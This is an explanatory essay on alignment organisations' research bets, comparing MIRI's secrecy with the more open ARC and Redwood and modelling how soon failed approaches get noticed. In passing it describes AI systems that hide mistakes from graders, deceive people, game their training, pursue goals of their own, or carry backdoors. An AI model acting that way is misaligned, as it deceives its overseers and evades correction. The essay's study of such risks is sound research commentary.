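# Secrecy, Published Negative Results and Outside Tests of AI Alignment Research Bets

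## What an alignment research bet is and how one can fail

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend, while capabilities research concerns what the systems can do at all. A capable system may not do what people intend, because engineers do not write its behaviour rule by rule. They build a neural network, a very large web of adjustable numbers, and a training procedure called gradient descent changes those numbers little by little until the network scores well on its tasks. A network with a good score may have learned what its trainers wanted, or it may have learned something else that earns the same score, such as hiding its mistakes from whoever grades it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, works on intent alignment, which it describes as training powerful models to be helpful and honest when they might otherwise manipulate and deceive people. In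 *Returning to ARC*, its founder, Paul Christiano (2026), estimated a 20–30% chance that existing methods of aligning and controlling AI will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

A research bet is a decision to put most of a team's effort into one approach to alignment before anyone knows whether it works. Several organisations have made such bets, and some disclosed more than others. MIRI and Conjecture kept much of their research private, partly because they feared it would speed up capabilities. ARC, Redwood Research and Google DeepMind published far more, and in some cases asked for objections or reported their own failures. Only a handful of cases bear on whether openness changed how soon anyone noticed that a bet had failed, and comparing them requires carefully defined terms.

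### The organisations and their bets

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI, but it switched its aim to alignment around 2003 (MIRI 2024, *Mission and Strategy Update*). It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2023 (MIRI 2024, end-of-year update). Its bet was a set of engineering-heavy research directions, begun in 2017, aimed at finding a way to build AI on foundations other than gradient descent.

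Conjecture, a London company, started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, and first sought money from the established funders of alignment research, according to its *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022). It initially worked on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, and on theories of how language models behave. Late that year, it narrowed its work to a single agenda.

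ARC dates from April 2021, when Christiano (2021) introduced it in *Announcing the alignment research center*. It has had as few as four permanent staff, according to its own job page, and had received just over $260,000 from the funder Open Philanthropy by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center* entry. Its theoretical bet is that researchers can explain why a network behaves as it does well enough to predict when it will misbehave.

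Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, bet first on adversarial training (training a model on inputs that people have devised to make it fail) and then on interpretability. Open Philanthropy recommended $9.42 million for it in a first set of grants, then added $10.7 million in August 2022 and $5.3 million in a later grant. Redwood had ten staff in October 2021, later shrank to two, and was back to twelve when its leaders, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, recorded *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026.

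Google DeepMind, founded in London in 2010 as DeepMind, has thousands of employees and belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, so its safety teams depend on corporate funding. The main bet here is its interpretability researchers' investment in sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once.

### Why stake years on one approach

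MIRI's leaders focused their research partly out of haste. When they announced new directions in 2018, they thought AI was a likely cause of catastrophe, did not know how long the world had, and wanted to tackle the central problems directly. Redwood Research gave a more ordinary reason on the Effective Altruism Forum in October 2021. It guessed that an organisation has to concentrate on alignment to produce much good alignment research, and it cited the standard advice that start-ups should focus. Conjecture's leaders still believed that the field needed a larger portfolio of bets, but they had limited funds, so they chose one agenda for the time being.

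Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Including smaller benefits, he estimates that its work over the next few years reduces the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of per cent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. He thinks this is worthwhile because the more popular approaches may all fail together. Much current research adjusts the details of training in the hope that a model will learn the right thing. If very capable models learn to game their training regardless of those details, all such projects will fail, so an approach without that weakness is worth more than its odds alone suggest.

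On this reasoning, a sensible bet will usually fail, so its failure does not show that the organisation chose badly. The avoidable loss is the time researchers spend on a bet after the evidence points against it, which is why it matters how soon they notice.

### Infohazards, negative results, counterexamples and baselines

An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spreads. For example, a burglar could use the dates of a family's holiday. In alignment research, the word mostly refers to insights that would speed up AI capabilities. Worry about such insights was one reason for MIRI's 2018 rule that results stay internal unless someone decides to release them.

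A negative result is a finding that a method does not work, or does no better than a simpler one. If a gardener gives an expensive feed to half the tomato plants and then picks the same weight of tomatoes from both halves, that is a negative result. It is still useful, at least to neighbours deciding whether to buy the feed. Redwood's staff were likewise unsure in 2021 whether to count their own well-run projects as failures when they produced null results. They thought the word "failure" fitted best when someone could have known the reason for the null result beforehand.

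A counterexample is a specific case, real or imagined, in which a proposed method would give the wrong outcome. Suppose parents want a child to eat dinner, so they let the child leave the table as soon as the plate is empty. A counterexample is a child who empties the plate by feeding a dog under the table. The parents can think of this case without trying the rule.

A baseline is a simple existing method that a new one must beat to be worth using. Predicting that tomorrow's weather will match today's is free and often right, so a paid forecast has to do better. Redwood's staff stressed baselines because they thought machine learning papers often report that a new technique beats an old one, even though the old one does just as well in competent hands. Researchers proposing a new technique have little incentive to check this.

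### Four kinds of failure

A counterexample can refute an approach without an experiment. ARC works this way. Its researchers are dissatisfied with any algorithm if they can see a plausible story of how it eventually breaks down, so they discard most ideas without building them. This is fast, but ARC concedes that it may rule out approaches that would have worked, because real networks might have some helpful structure that the imagined case leaves out. A refutation of this sort shows that an approach cannot be relied on in every case, but not that it would have failed in practice.

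Other methods work to some degree but do worse than a baseline. Redwood spent part of 2022 or early 2023 on detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. The team began with complicated methods that drew on its interpretability research. Simple baselines did better, and Greenblatt says the team was slow to find this out. He also says that without very good benchmarks, it is hard to show that a complicated method beats a simple one. A weak benchmark can therefore hide a complicated method's real advantage.

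An approach may also be too slow for the time available. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, gave this as the main reason for the loss of hope in the 2017 programme in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020). He wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep their main efforts there. That judgement depends on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, and someone who expected it in fifty years could have continued after seeing the same research.

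Some bets are set aside before anyone learns whether they would have worked. ARC hoped for a time to build what it calls mechanistic anomaly detection, which would use an understanding of why a model normally gives good answers to flag an answer that looks good but came about in some other way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher writes that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the work is mostly on hold. Many of his colleagues remain optimistic. Similarly, Redwood wrote a good deal in 2023 about consistency losses, a family of training methods, but didn't find an experiment it wanted to run. Greenblatt still thinks the area is promising.

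The categories overlap. MIRI stopped because progress was slow, but Soares could not say whether this was due to poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory, and some of his colleagues kept trying to rescue the work. MIRI had decided where to put its people without establishing whether the ideas were right.

### Why theory rarely gets a clean verdict

An experiment can give a clear answer when the researchers decide in advance what they will measure and what result would count against them. Redwood's backdoor project more or less did this by comparing the scores of several methods on one task. Theoretical programmes usually have no score, and neither do some programmes with a lot of engineering. In the 2017 programme, MIRI's researchers wrote software to test their intuitions, but their stated aim was "deconfusion", by which Soares meant becoming able to think about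 a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was logical induction, a MIRI result about how a reasoner could give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that it has not proved. A few years before that result, MIRI's researchers could not write down any theory of how to do this. Soares valued the change in understanding and did not expect machine learning engineers to find any use for the algorithm. He granted that one had to judge this kind of progress mostly by abstract argument, with only weak support from demonstrations.

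A lack of results is hard to interpret too. Soares compared MIRI's work to the notes of Michael Faraday, who filled hundreds of pages with observations on electricity and magnetism before James Clerk Maxwell described them in a few equations. A programme at that early stage can look just like one that is going nowhere. In a comment on MIRI's 2024 strategy update, one reader argued against despair because perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried original lines of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions, so their lack of success proved little. That is a fair point, but people could use the same argument to defend any programme indefinitely unless its researchers say beforehand what would count as failure.

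Christiano calls ARC's current bet specific and falsifiable, and thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months. Part of the bet concerns estimating a network's average output. The obvious method is sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and taking the mean. Making the typical error ten times smaller this way takes a hundred times as many runs. ARC conjectures that for any type of network there is a method that works from the network's internal numbers, never assumes that unseen cases resemble seen ones, and does at least as well as sampling on average over random networks of that type. Accuracy and running time are both measurable, and ARC already has a method that beats sampling for one simple type of network, the multilayer perceptron.

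Trained networks differ from random ones because training gives them structure. ARC has no non-trivial example of a trained network that it fully understands, and the same researcher writes that continued failure on toy examples would be "a huge red flag". The programme's broadest claim, that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, is even harder to test. A network that nobody can explain would not refute it, because someone might find the explanation later.

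### Four dates

The *start of the bet* is when an organisation commits most of a team's effort to the approach. The idea may be older. MIRI dates its programme from 2017, although MIRI researcher Benya Fallenstein began a predecessor around 2015.

The *first outside objection* is the first time someone outside the organisation gives a specific reason why the approach will fail. General scepticism about the organisation and remarks that the work looks odd do not count.

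*Internal recognition* is the point at which the organisation's own researchers conclude that the bet has failed. It is the hardest of these dates to establish, because people change their minds gradually and outsiders mostly depend on the researchers' later recollections. Buck Shlegeris, one of Redwood's leaders, recalls that in about December 2022, during a break in an interpretability course Redwood was running, he wondered whether the field deserved so much of their effort. Ryan Greenblatt, in the same conversation, remembers that they were already much more pessimistic before the course began.

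*Public acknowledgement* is when the organisation says publicly that the bet has failed, normally in a dated document. MIRI did so in a post of 21 December 2020. The time between internal recognition and public acknowledgement measures candour. The time between the start of the bet and internal recognition measures how quickly the researchers could see the problem. A policy of publishing everything might bring acknowledgement closer to recognition without helping the researchers see the problem any sooner.

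### Mixed cases

None of the five is wholly secret or wholly open. In 2020, while its nondisclosure rule was in force, MIRI published work on Cartesian frames, a new mathematical description of agents and their surroundings, and on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning for cases where all the hypotheses under consideration may be false. It warned readers that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole. Conjecture published its infohazard policy and admitted in a 2022 retrospective that it had achieved little in its first eight months. Among the more open groups, Redwood's leaders told the story of that December in a podcast three years later, and Google DeepMind belongs to a company with commercial reasons to keep details of its models secret.

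These organisations differ in how they judge progress as well as in how open they are. MIRI's undisclosed programme included software and experiments, but its researchers judged progress mostly by abstract argument. Redwood and Google DeepMind mostly run experiments that yield a score, so a quicker verdict on their bets might be due more to the scores than to publication. ARC is both open and theoretical, so it is the most useful case for separating the two explanations.

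## How insiders and outsiders notice that a bet has failed

Before a team gives up a failed bet, someone has to state a claim that could turn out to be wrong, and someone who can test it has to see it and run the test. The result then has to reach the people who decide what the team works on, and they have to act on it.

In one psychology case, this happened quickly. Ben Jones, Lisa DeBruine and their co-authors reported in 2015 that women's preference for attractive make-up was stronger when their testosterone was high, and released their data and analysis code. Not long afterwards, a colleague who planned to use the files in a statistics workshop noticed that the analysis did not allow the effect to vary between women. The team spent a couple of days checking and agreed that the key effect was no longer statistically significant once the analysis allowed for this variation. They asked the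 journal to retract the paper. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects this account and twelve others from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own findings.

The colleague had not set out to check the paper. A secret project cannot get that sort of accidental help.

### What secrecy and openness each slow down

Outsiders cannot test a claim that is kept secret. Secrecy may also leave the claim vague, since colleagues who share assumptions can discuss an idea for months without writing down an exact version. But insiders can still test whatever they like, and they know things that readers of a published paper do not. In one of the accounts that Rohrer and colleagues collected, Rickard Carlsson admits that a 2010 paper on measuring stereotypes left out a third test, which would have undermined the claim to a completely new measure. Readers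 could not have discovered this from the paper. A researcher in a small team who finds a problem can also tell the director the same day, while an outsider first has to get the director's attention.

Openness takes time away from testing ideas, because researchers have to write for strangers. Conjecture later regretted how much it had polished its work, and MIRI expected privacy to speed up its researchers' thinking. Polishing can also remove evidence. Christopher Chabris recalls submitting a paper on chess masters that reported two experiments. The journal asked the authors to remove the first experiment because its result fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they agreed.

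A researcher who has defended an approach in public may also find it harder to drop because their reputation is tied to it. Rohrer and colleagues also surveyed 316 scientists, and 44% had lost confidence in at least one of their own findings. Only 17% of the cases they described were on the public record. Of those who had kept quiet, 68% said they weren't sure enough, 33% worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings and 24% worried about how others would see it. They recruited participants through social media and mailing lists, so the percentages may not hold for scientists in general. The survey also had no comparison group of unpublished findings, so it can't show that publishing made anyone slower to see a mistake. It does show that scientists can lose confidence in their published work without saying so publicly.

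### A simple model of detection

Whether openness speeds up discovery depends on how much outsiders add and how much time insiders lose. A small model with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off.

Suppose a bet has a fatal flaw. Insiders find it at a rate of *a* per year, and outsiders would find it at a rate of *b* per year if they could see everything. Only a share *v* of the work is visible, and this reduces the outsiders' rate in proportion, to *vb*. If the two groups search independently and their rates stay constant, the combined rate is *a* + *vb*. The chance that nobody has found the flaw after *t* years is then e^(−(*a* + *vb*)*t*), and the expected time to discovery is

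1 / (*a* + *vb*).

With *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.8, the results are as follows.

| Share visible (*v*) | Combined rate per year | Expected time to discovery | Chance that the flaw is still unfound after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.67 years | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.25 years | 9% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.83 years | 3% |

Making a quarter of the work visible brings half of the total gain in time, so a team might get much of the benefit without publishing everything.

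A fully secret team would notice a failed bet as quickly as a fully open one only if secrecy tripled its insiders' rate, from 0.4 to 1.2. If secrecy made them only 50% faster, the expected time would be 1.67 years, twice as long as under full openness.

These results depend on outsiders being good at finding flaws. In general, secrecy has to multiply the insiders' rate by 1 + *b*/*a* to match the speed of full openness. If few outsiders care about the project and *b* is only 0.05, full openness shortens the expected time from 2.5 years to 2.2, and secrecy matches that by making insiders an eighth faster. If writing for the public also takes up a quarter of the researchers' time and cuts *a* to 0.3, the open team needs almost 2.9 years, which is longer than the secret one. With the original *b* of 0.8, the same loss of time hardly matters, because discovery still takes only about 0.9 years.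 People who disagree about whether secrecy is faster may therefore just disagree about how many capable outsiders would look for flaws.

### Whether outsiders look

Published machine learning papers get much less checking than one might hope. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) ran a GPT-5-based checker on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two leading conferences and a journal. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. Most were minor, but between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one that could affect how a reader understands the results. When the researchers checked 316 of the flagged mistakes by hand, 83% were real. The checker also missed 40% of the errors they had planted in other papers as a test.

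Outsiders can be very quick to notice a failure when they are interested. One of the outstanding papers at a large 2022 conference claimed that a way of condensing training data would protect people's privacy, and other researchers replied within the year that it was no better than a naive baseline. Problems took longer to be reported in deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error. In 2021, a team re-examined more than sixteen prominent publications, some six years old, and concluded that many of the algorithms were not the improvements claimed. Both cases come from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*.

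Some outsiders find a flaw and do little about it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who noticed that a paper had compared its new training method with a badly tuned rival. The researcher mentioned this on Twitter but never wrote it up, believing the field would not value such a paper. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that part of their evidence is anecdotal, because little peer-reviewed research exists on what happens to critiques after publication. Conferences have begun to invite more of this kind of work. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* announces an experimental track for 2026 that accepts failed attempts to reproduce a result, and the ICBINB workshop at ICLR, another conference, asked for negative results on language models, including on aligning them.

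Publication doesn't make everything visible either. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that around half of papers at leading machine learning conferences have public code, and cites another count of only 20% for three conferences in 2024. Without the code, an outsider may have to rebuild the experiment before testing anything.

### Where the model's other assumptions fail

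The model treats the visible share as a random sample, but organisations choose what to show. Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. The 2025 paper *The Leaderboard Illusion* found in simulations that testing ten versions this way raised the best score by about 100 points. Likewise, a research team could publish half of its work but withhold every failed experiment, leaving outsiders little chance of finding the flaw.

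The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because outsiders who trained in the same places and read the same papers may overlook the same things. For a rough idea of how much this matters, consider a test of AI reviewers in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven systems and configurations. The best caught 71 errors, and all eleven together caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing. If people are at all like these systems, a second team with different habits is more useful than a second look by the first team.

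All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. Adding readers helps much less when the evidence is missing from the page. Litvak did not count false alarms and checked only some of the scoring by hand, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain.

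The best system cost about 30 cents a paper, which suggests that cheap AI checking will raise *b*, at least for mistakes that a careful reader could spot. It should raise *a* too, since a secret team can run a model on its own notes. But AI cannot check arguments that nobody has written down.

Constant rates are also a simplification. Someone will probably find an obvious flaw in the first few months, so a flaw that survives for two years is likely to be hard to spot, and the rates should fall over time. The rates could also rise, because a theory may make no testable prediction for years, during which neither group can refute it, and then make one that anyone can check in a week.

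Finally, the model covers only noticing that a bet has failed, not convincing the people who run the project. An outsider may need months to convince them, and may never succeed. Insiders have an advantage in convincing them because their leaders already trust them.

### Results that nobody writes up

A policy of publishing results does not help if researchers never write up the bad ones. In *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) followed 221 studies from 2002 to 2012, using the archive of a programme that pays for survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. The archive lists every study the programme paid for, so they could count the ones that were never written up. They sorted the studies by whether the results supported the researchers' hypotheses.

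About 60% of the studies with strong results were published, compared with half of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results. Among the studies they did write up, the strength of the results made no significant difference to publication. So most of the unpublished null results never reached an editor.

Franco and colleagues also had emails from 26 researchers who had got a null result and written no paper. Fifteen thought that a null result had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other work. Two eventually published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples. The researchers expected no reward for writing up their null results, and some had lost interest, but nobody had required them to keep the results secret.

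Registered reports are meant to change that reward. Researchers submit their question and method to a journal, reviewers assess the plan, and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary hypothesis-testing papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

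Some of this gap may have nothing to do with selective publication, because the researchers chose the format themselves and may have used registered reports for ideas they already doubted. Poor quality in the registered reports is a less likely explanation. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers on similar topics and about equally novel. The 96% figure also does not apply to every science. In sports science, *The Uptake of Preregistration* found support for the hypothesis in only 55.5% of 1,206 articles that stated one, although just 10% of the wider set of articles had registered their plans in advance.

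The evidence from machine learning is less direct, because researchers mostly start from published papers and have to infer what is missing. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, reviewed 82 articles that used machine learning to solve equations about fluids and compared its speed with that of a standard method. Of these, 76 claimed to beat the standard method, but 60 of those had used a weak baseline. Some had compared a fast, rough answer from a neural network with a slow, highly accurate one from the standard method, which would also have been faster at lower accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard method won seven. This supports the suspicion of such comparisons among Redwood's staff.

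McGreivy and Hakim also found a natural experiment in 60 papers that used a technique specialists know to be slower than standard methods. Only 8% of these papers mentioned speed in their abstracts, compared with 80% of the 76 papers that claimed their method was faster or needed less computation. It is hard to think of an innocent reason for such a large gap, though McGreivy and Hakim call it evidence of biased reporting, not proof.

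More recent work supports this. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, analysed 347 papers from a 2023 conference, more than 80% of which claimed that a new method beat earlier ones. The typical improvement was about one percentage point. In papers on sorting images into categories, the typical test used 500 images, and the researchers calculated that establishing so small a difference would take at least eight times as many. For 86% of these papers, they estimated that the chance of a false claim was above 5%. They had to estimate how similar the competing models' answers were, because papers rarely report this, but the conclusion held under other reasonable estimates.

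None of this shows how many machine learning projects end without a paper. In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) argues that failed projects are now worth recording because language models can search the records easily, but offers no new data.

### How far this applies to alignment teams

The publication studies measure what gets into print, not how long a flaw survives, so they don't provide values for *a* or *b*. They also concern academics, whose careers depend on papers, while an alignment nonprofit depends more on its donors. That dependence could make a team more or less willing to admit failure. A donor who wants honest reports may reward the admission, while a donor who was attracted by the bet itself may stop giving.

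In a team of ten, everyone, including the leaders, probably knows which projects were dropped, even if nobody writes up the null results. Leaving them unwritten mainly affects people outside the team. Other groups may spend a year on the same idea, and outsiders who could have explained that the idea failed for a reason that also threatens the rest of the programme don't see the result.

Alignment also has fewer outsiders who could check a bet. NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025, so even a neglected topic in machine learning has some experts, but far fewer people have tried original approaches to alignment. An unfamiliar theory may take months to learn, and few people have a reason to learn it. That suggests a low *b* for theoretical bets. Finding a counterexample requires no experiment, though, so a handful of interested readers might be enough.

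Alignment bets also tend to end less clearly than survey experiments. Lee separates failures caused by a flawed method from sound studies that find no effect, and classes a failure as ambiguous when nobody can tell which it was. MIRI's 2017 programme is ambiguous in this sense, since Soares could not say why progress had been so slow. Other researchers learn less from a published result like that than from a clean null result, and some might wrongly conclude that the idea itself doesn't work.

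Registered reports would suit some of these bets better than others, because reviewers can approve a plan only if it contains a definite test. Redwood could have written such a plan for its comparison of backdoor detectors, and ARC could write one for its conjecture about estimating a network's average output. MIRI's programme aimed to make researchers less confused, so it is hard to see what test MIRI could have registered.

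## MIRI's nondisclosure rule and the programme it covered

In December 2017 MIRI asked donors for money to hire about ten researchers over two years, most of them software engineers. Until then, it had known how to speed up its research only by hiring an unusual kind of mathematician. The engineers would turn some of its ideas into working programs. Within a year, MIRI had decided to keep most of the results private.

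### What MIRI was trying to build

The programme followed from MIRI's view that the builders of advanced AI would need to explain what each part of their system was working on and how the parts fitted together, much as a security engineer can explain why a well-designed program has no unexpected holes (MIRI, 2017). MIRI thought that most kinds of AI would take years to align if developers left alignment until after building it, so it wanted to influence which kind people built first.

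People who train networks by gradient descent get no such explanation. In MIRI's 2018 update, Soares compared gradient descent with evolution, which selected people's ancestors for leaving offspring but produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. A trained network could similarly fail to pursue what its trainers intended.

MIRI described the new research only by its themes. The most ambitious was to find new foundations for optimisation, the process of searching for whatever scores best on some measure. MIRI wanted something as widely applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start, even if it was slower or harder to use. It also hoped to make parts of an AI's thinking easy to follow without returning to older symbolic AI, which was fairly easy to follow because programmers wrote its rules by hand. Its researchers also experimented with alignment problems they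 considered deeper than any yet set up on a computer.

As an example of the questions MIRI hoped to answer, Soares asked whether there is a loophole-free way to put an upper limit on how much optimisation happens inside an optimiser. The question matters because a system that searches for good answers may create smaller searchers within itself, each with its own goal.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians, and the team often used type theory to think about it. Type theory is a branch of logic that sorts expressions into kinds and rules out meaningless combinations. In 2018 MIRI hired Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell developer who wanted programming languages to be fast and to allow strong guarantees about what a program will do. Kmett described his job as looking for obstacles in neighbouring research that he could remove for his colleagues.

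MIRI had warned donors in 2017 that "most things tried don't work". A year later Soares was more hopeful. He wrote that nobody at MIRI expected the research to fail soon, and that some of his colleagues thought it might offer a way to approach every basic alignment problem, at least for AI with limited tasks. He also reported that he had stumbled on a solution to an older MIRI problem, how an AI could trust the successors it builds, and said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually."

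### The rule of November 2018

MIRI announced the nondisclosed-by-default rule on 22 November 2018. Most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", usually based on a specific safety benefit that MIRI expected from the release. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction so far to worries about dangerous uses of AI.

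The rule kept results secret unless someone decided to release them. MIRI did not say who would make that decision, and it set no date for reviewing old results.

In practice the researchers had a large say in what was published. Soares thought that if everyone involved in a programme considered it obviously fit to publish, they should publish it without any bureaucracy. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, agreed with MIRI that his own research would be public by default. One colleague's doubts were probably enough to keep a result private, at least until someone made a formal decision. The rules were stricter at MIRI's closed retreats and in its closed rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would get out, except perhaps after "some lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process" and with everyone's active support.

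The rule also ended MIRI's useful habit of scoring its research against predictions, which was one of the few ways a theoretical team could be visibly wrong. Scott Garrabrant, who led MIRI's older and more mathematical research, had predicted how much progress its public work would make in 2018 in each of five categories, on a scale where 1 meant limited progress and 3 meant modest progress. MIRI published his scores in its review of that year. The public work matched his predictions in two categories and fell short in three, including one where he had predicted a 3 and gave a 1. More of the research had stayed private than he had expected, so MIRI warned readers not to take the scores as a measure of its overall progress. It made no predictions for 2019 because it could not tell what it would disclose.

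### Why MIRI stopped publishing most results

Soares's first reason for secrecy was urgency, which had also led MIRI to focus its research. But urgency favours secrecy only if secrecy speeds up the work, and it also makes a wasted year more harmful. A short deadline even weakens another of MIRI's reasons, the concern that its ideas might advance AI capabilities. Soares accepted that they were unlikely to have much influence on capabilities if deep learning was already on the brink of general AI. But his colleagues disagreed about how much time was left, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if general AI came soon.

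He also thought that half-formed ideas were of little use to anyone else. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them. In the previous section's model, this amounts to claiming that *b*, the rate at which outsiders would find a flaw, was low. If so, secrecy would have been worthwhile even if it sped up the insiders only a little.

MIRI had some evidence to the contrary. In 2019, while the rule was in force, it published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper about trained systems that pursue goals of their own. Three of the paper's five authors were outside collaborators. MIRI (2019) reported that producing the paper had significantly clarified its thinking and that it was delighted with the research others had done in response. Soares had likewise said that writing the logical induction paper had made its authors less confused. Explaining an idea to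 strangers is therefore sometimes part of the research, although these ideas were fairly finished and MIRI worried mostly about unfinished ones.

Soares argued more carefully about capabilities, comparing two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates with an upper and a lower limit in place of a single number, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and publishing something similar about alignment would be safe. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning methods that can. Soares could not tell which of the two MIRI's ideas would resemble, and he thought it might take five or ten years to find out where an insight led.

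Nobody outside MIRI can check whether this fear was justified, because the work remains unpublished. The danger would have been greatest if the programme had succeeded, which it did not. Thomas Kwa, who worked on a later private project at MIRI in 2022 and 2023, proposed a different rule in *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience* (2023). He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a team could work in public until its results became impressive and then go private. That seems a better fit for a team with few results, but it relies on somebody recognising the important idea before publishing it, which Soares doubted anyone could do.

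MIRI's strongest reason for nondisclosure came from experience. Researchers who expected to publish avoided whole lines of thought because they had not yet checked whether the ideas might be dangerous. Soares had noticed this in himself. Researchers said they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely at closed retreats.

These reports describe how the thinking felt, and MIRI had no comparable open retreats. MIRI (2020) later observed that small retreats for alignment researchers tended to be unusually productive anyway. It supposed that much of this came from their novelty and short length, though it suspected other causes too. An open retreat might therefore have produced some of the same effect. Soares also mentioned, as a minor point, that people concentrate better when they are not imagining an audience, and that many start-up founders had found secrecy helpful. The founders'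 accounts may be a biased sample, because founders whom early criticism might have saved are probably asked less often.

Secrecy can also keep colleagues from sharing ideas with each other. Soares mentored Kwa's team but withheld most of his own technical ideas from it because he thought those ideas were too close to capabilities. The team needed his approval to pass on anything he had told them. In principle they could share their own ideas freely, but they would first have had to work out which ones came from his. Kwa says this strongly discouraged them from sharing anything. He thought full access to Soares's thinking would probably have made the project more successful.

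The last reason was that the rule let MIRI postpone deciding whether an idea was safe to share. Researchers could tell each other about it straight away and decide later whether to tell anyone else. By then MIRI would know more, and it could share a finding with only certain groups. Waiting is sensible because nobody can take back a publication, but the wait needs an end. Without a review date, an old result stays private unless someone cares enough to raise the question, and few people will do that for a project they have abandoned.

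### The costs MIRI expected

Soares listed five ways in which the rule would make MIRI's work harder. It would be harder to attract and assess new researchers. Researchers elsewhere would make less use of MIRI's insights, and MIRI would get fewer insights and less feedback from them. Donors would find it harder to judge whether the work deserved support. Keeping secrets would take time and strain relationships. Soares expected these problems to be substantial. He said MIRI would try to make up for the first, was not very worried about the second, and thought MIRI would probably bear the rest in full.

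Hiring held up fairly well. By December 2019 MIRI had added eight of the ten researchers it wanted, and a ninth, due in February, would bring the research team to 20. It found many of them through four-and-a-half-day workshops for programmers, where staff could get to know people without publishing anything. The fundraising results are harder to interpret. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* (2020) reported raising about $601,000 against a goal of $1 million, down from $951,000 the year before, but Open Philanthropy then gave $4.38 million in 2020.

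The list includes lost feedback, but Soares did not write that MIRI might take longer to find its own mistakes. Although lost feedback arguably covers this, a team that misses a decisive objection may spend years on something that cannot work, which is worse than the slower progress that comes from missing a helpful suggestion. The loss from a missed objection grows with the size of the team, and MIRI was in the middle of doubling its team.

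Kwa's project shows how this can happen. He and two colleagues started it in September 2022, and others joined later. They wanted to understand idealised forms of goal-directed thinking. They usually worked on a problem for a few days or months, then dropped it because they found it intractable or irrelevant. They met with Soares for about four hours a day in one week out of six. About a year in, they talked to Buck Shlegeris, and Kwa says he would have left sooner if he had heard Shlegeris's criticisms earlier. Shlegeris's main criticism was that their ideas were not different enough from those of other computer scientists to promise easy discoveries.

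That is one person's view, and a teammate who joined in May 2023 disagreed with the general impression he gave. Kwa also blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's methods and difficulty communicating with him. By March 2023 Kwa had noticed without outside help that the project was not producing enough concrete problems, and he had gone part-time. Secrecy may have delayed this realization by some months, but it did not prevent it. Shlegeris was also an unusual outsider because he had worked at MIRI. Few others could have understood the project quickly enough to give such useful criticism in a conversation.

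### From "steady progress" to "largely failed"

MIRI reported on its private research about once a year, without technical details.

| Year | MIRI's total spending | Its judgement of the new research |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | Steady and significant progress, but much slower than it would have liked |
| 2019 | about $6 million | Steady progress, but disappointing concrete results |
| 2020 | $7.7 million | Largely failed |

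The total of about $17 million includes MIRI's other research, workshops and offices, so the programme cost less than that, though MIRI called the programme its largest focus. MIRI spent more than the forecast $6.8 million in 2020, mostly because staff moved out of the city and took precautions during the pandemic.

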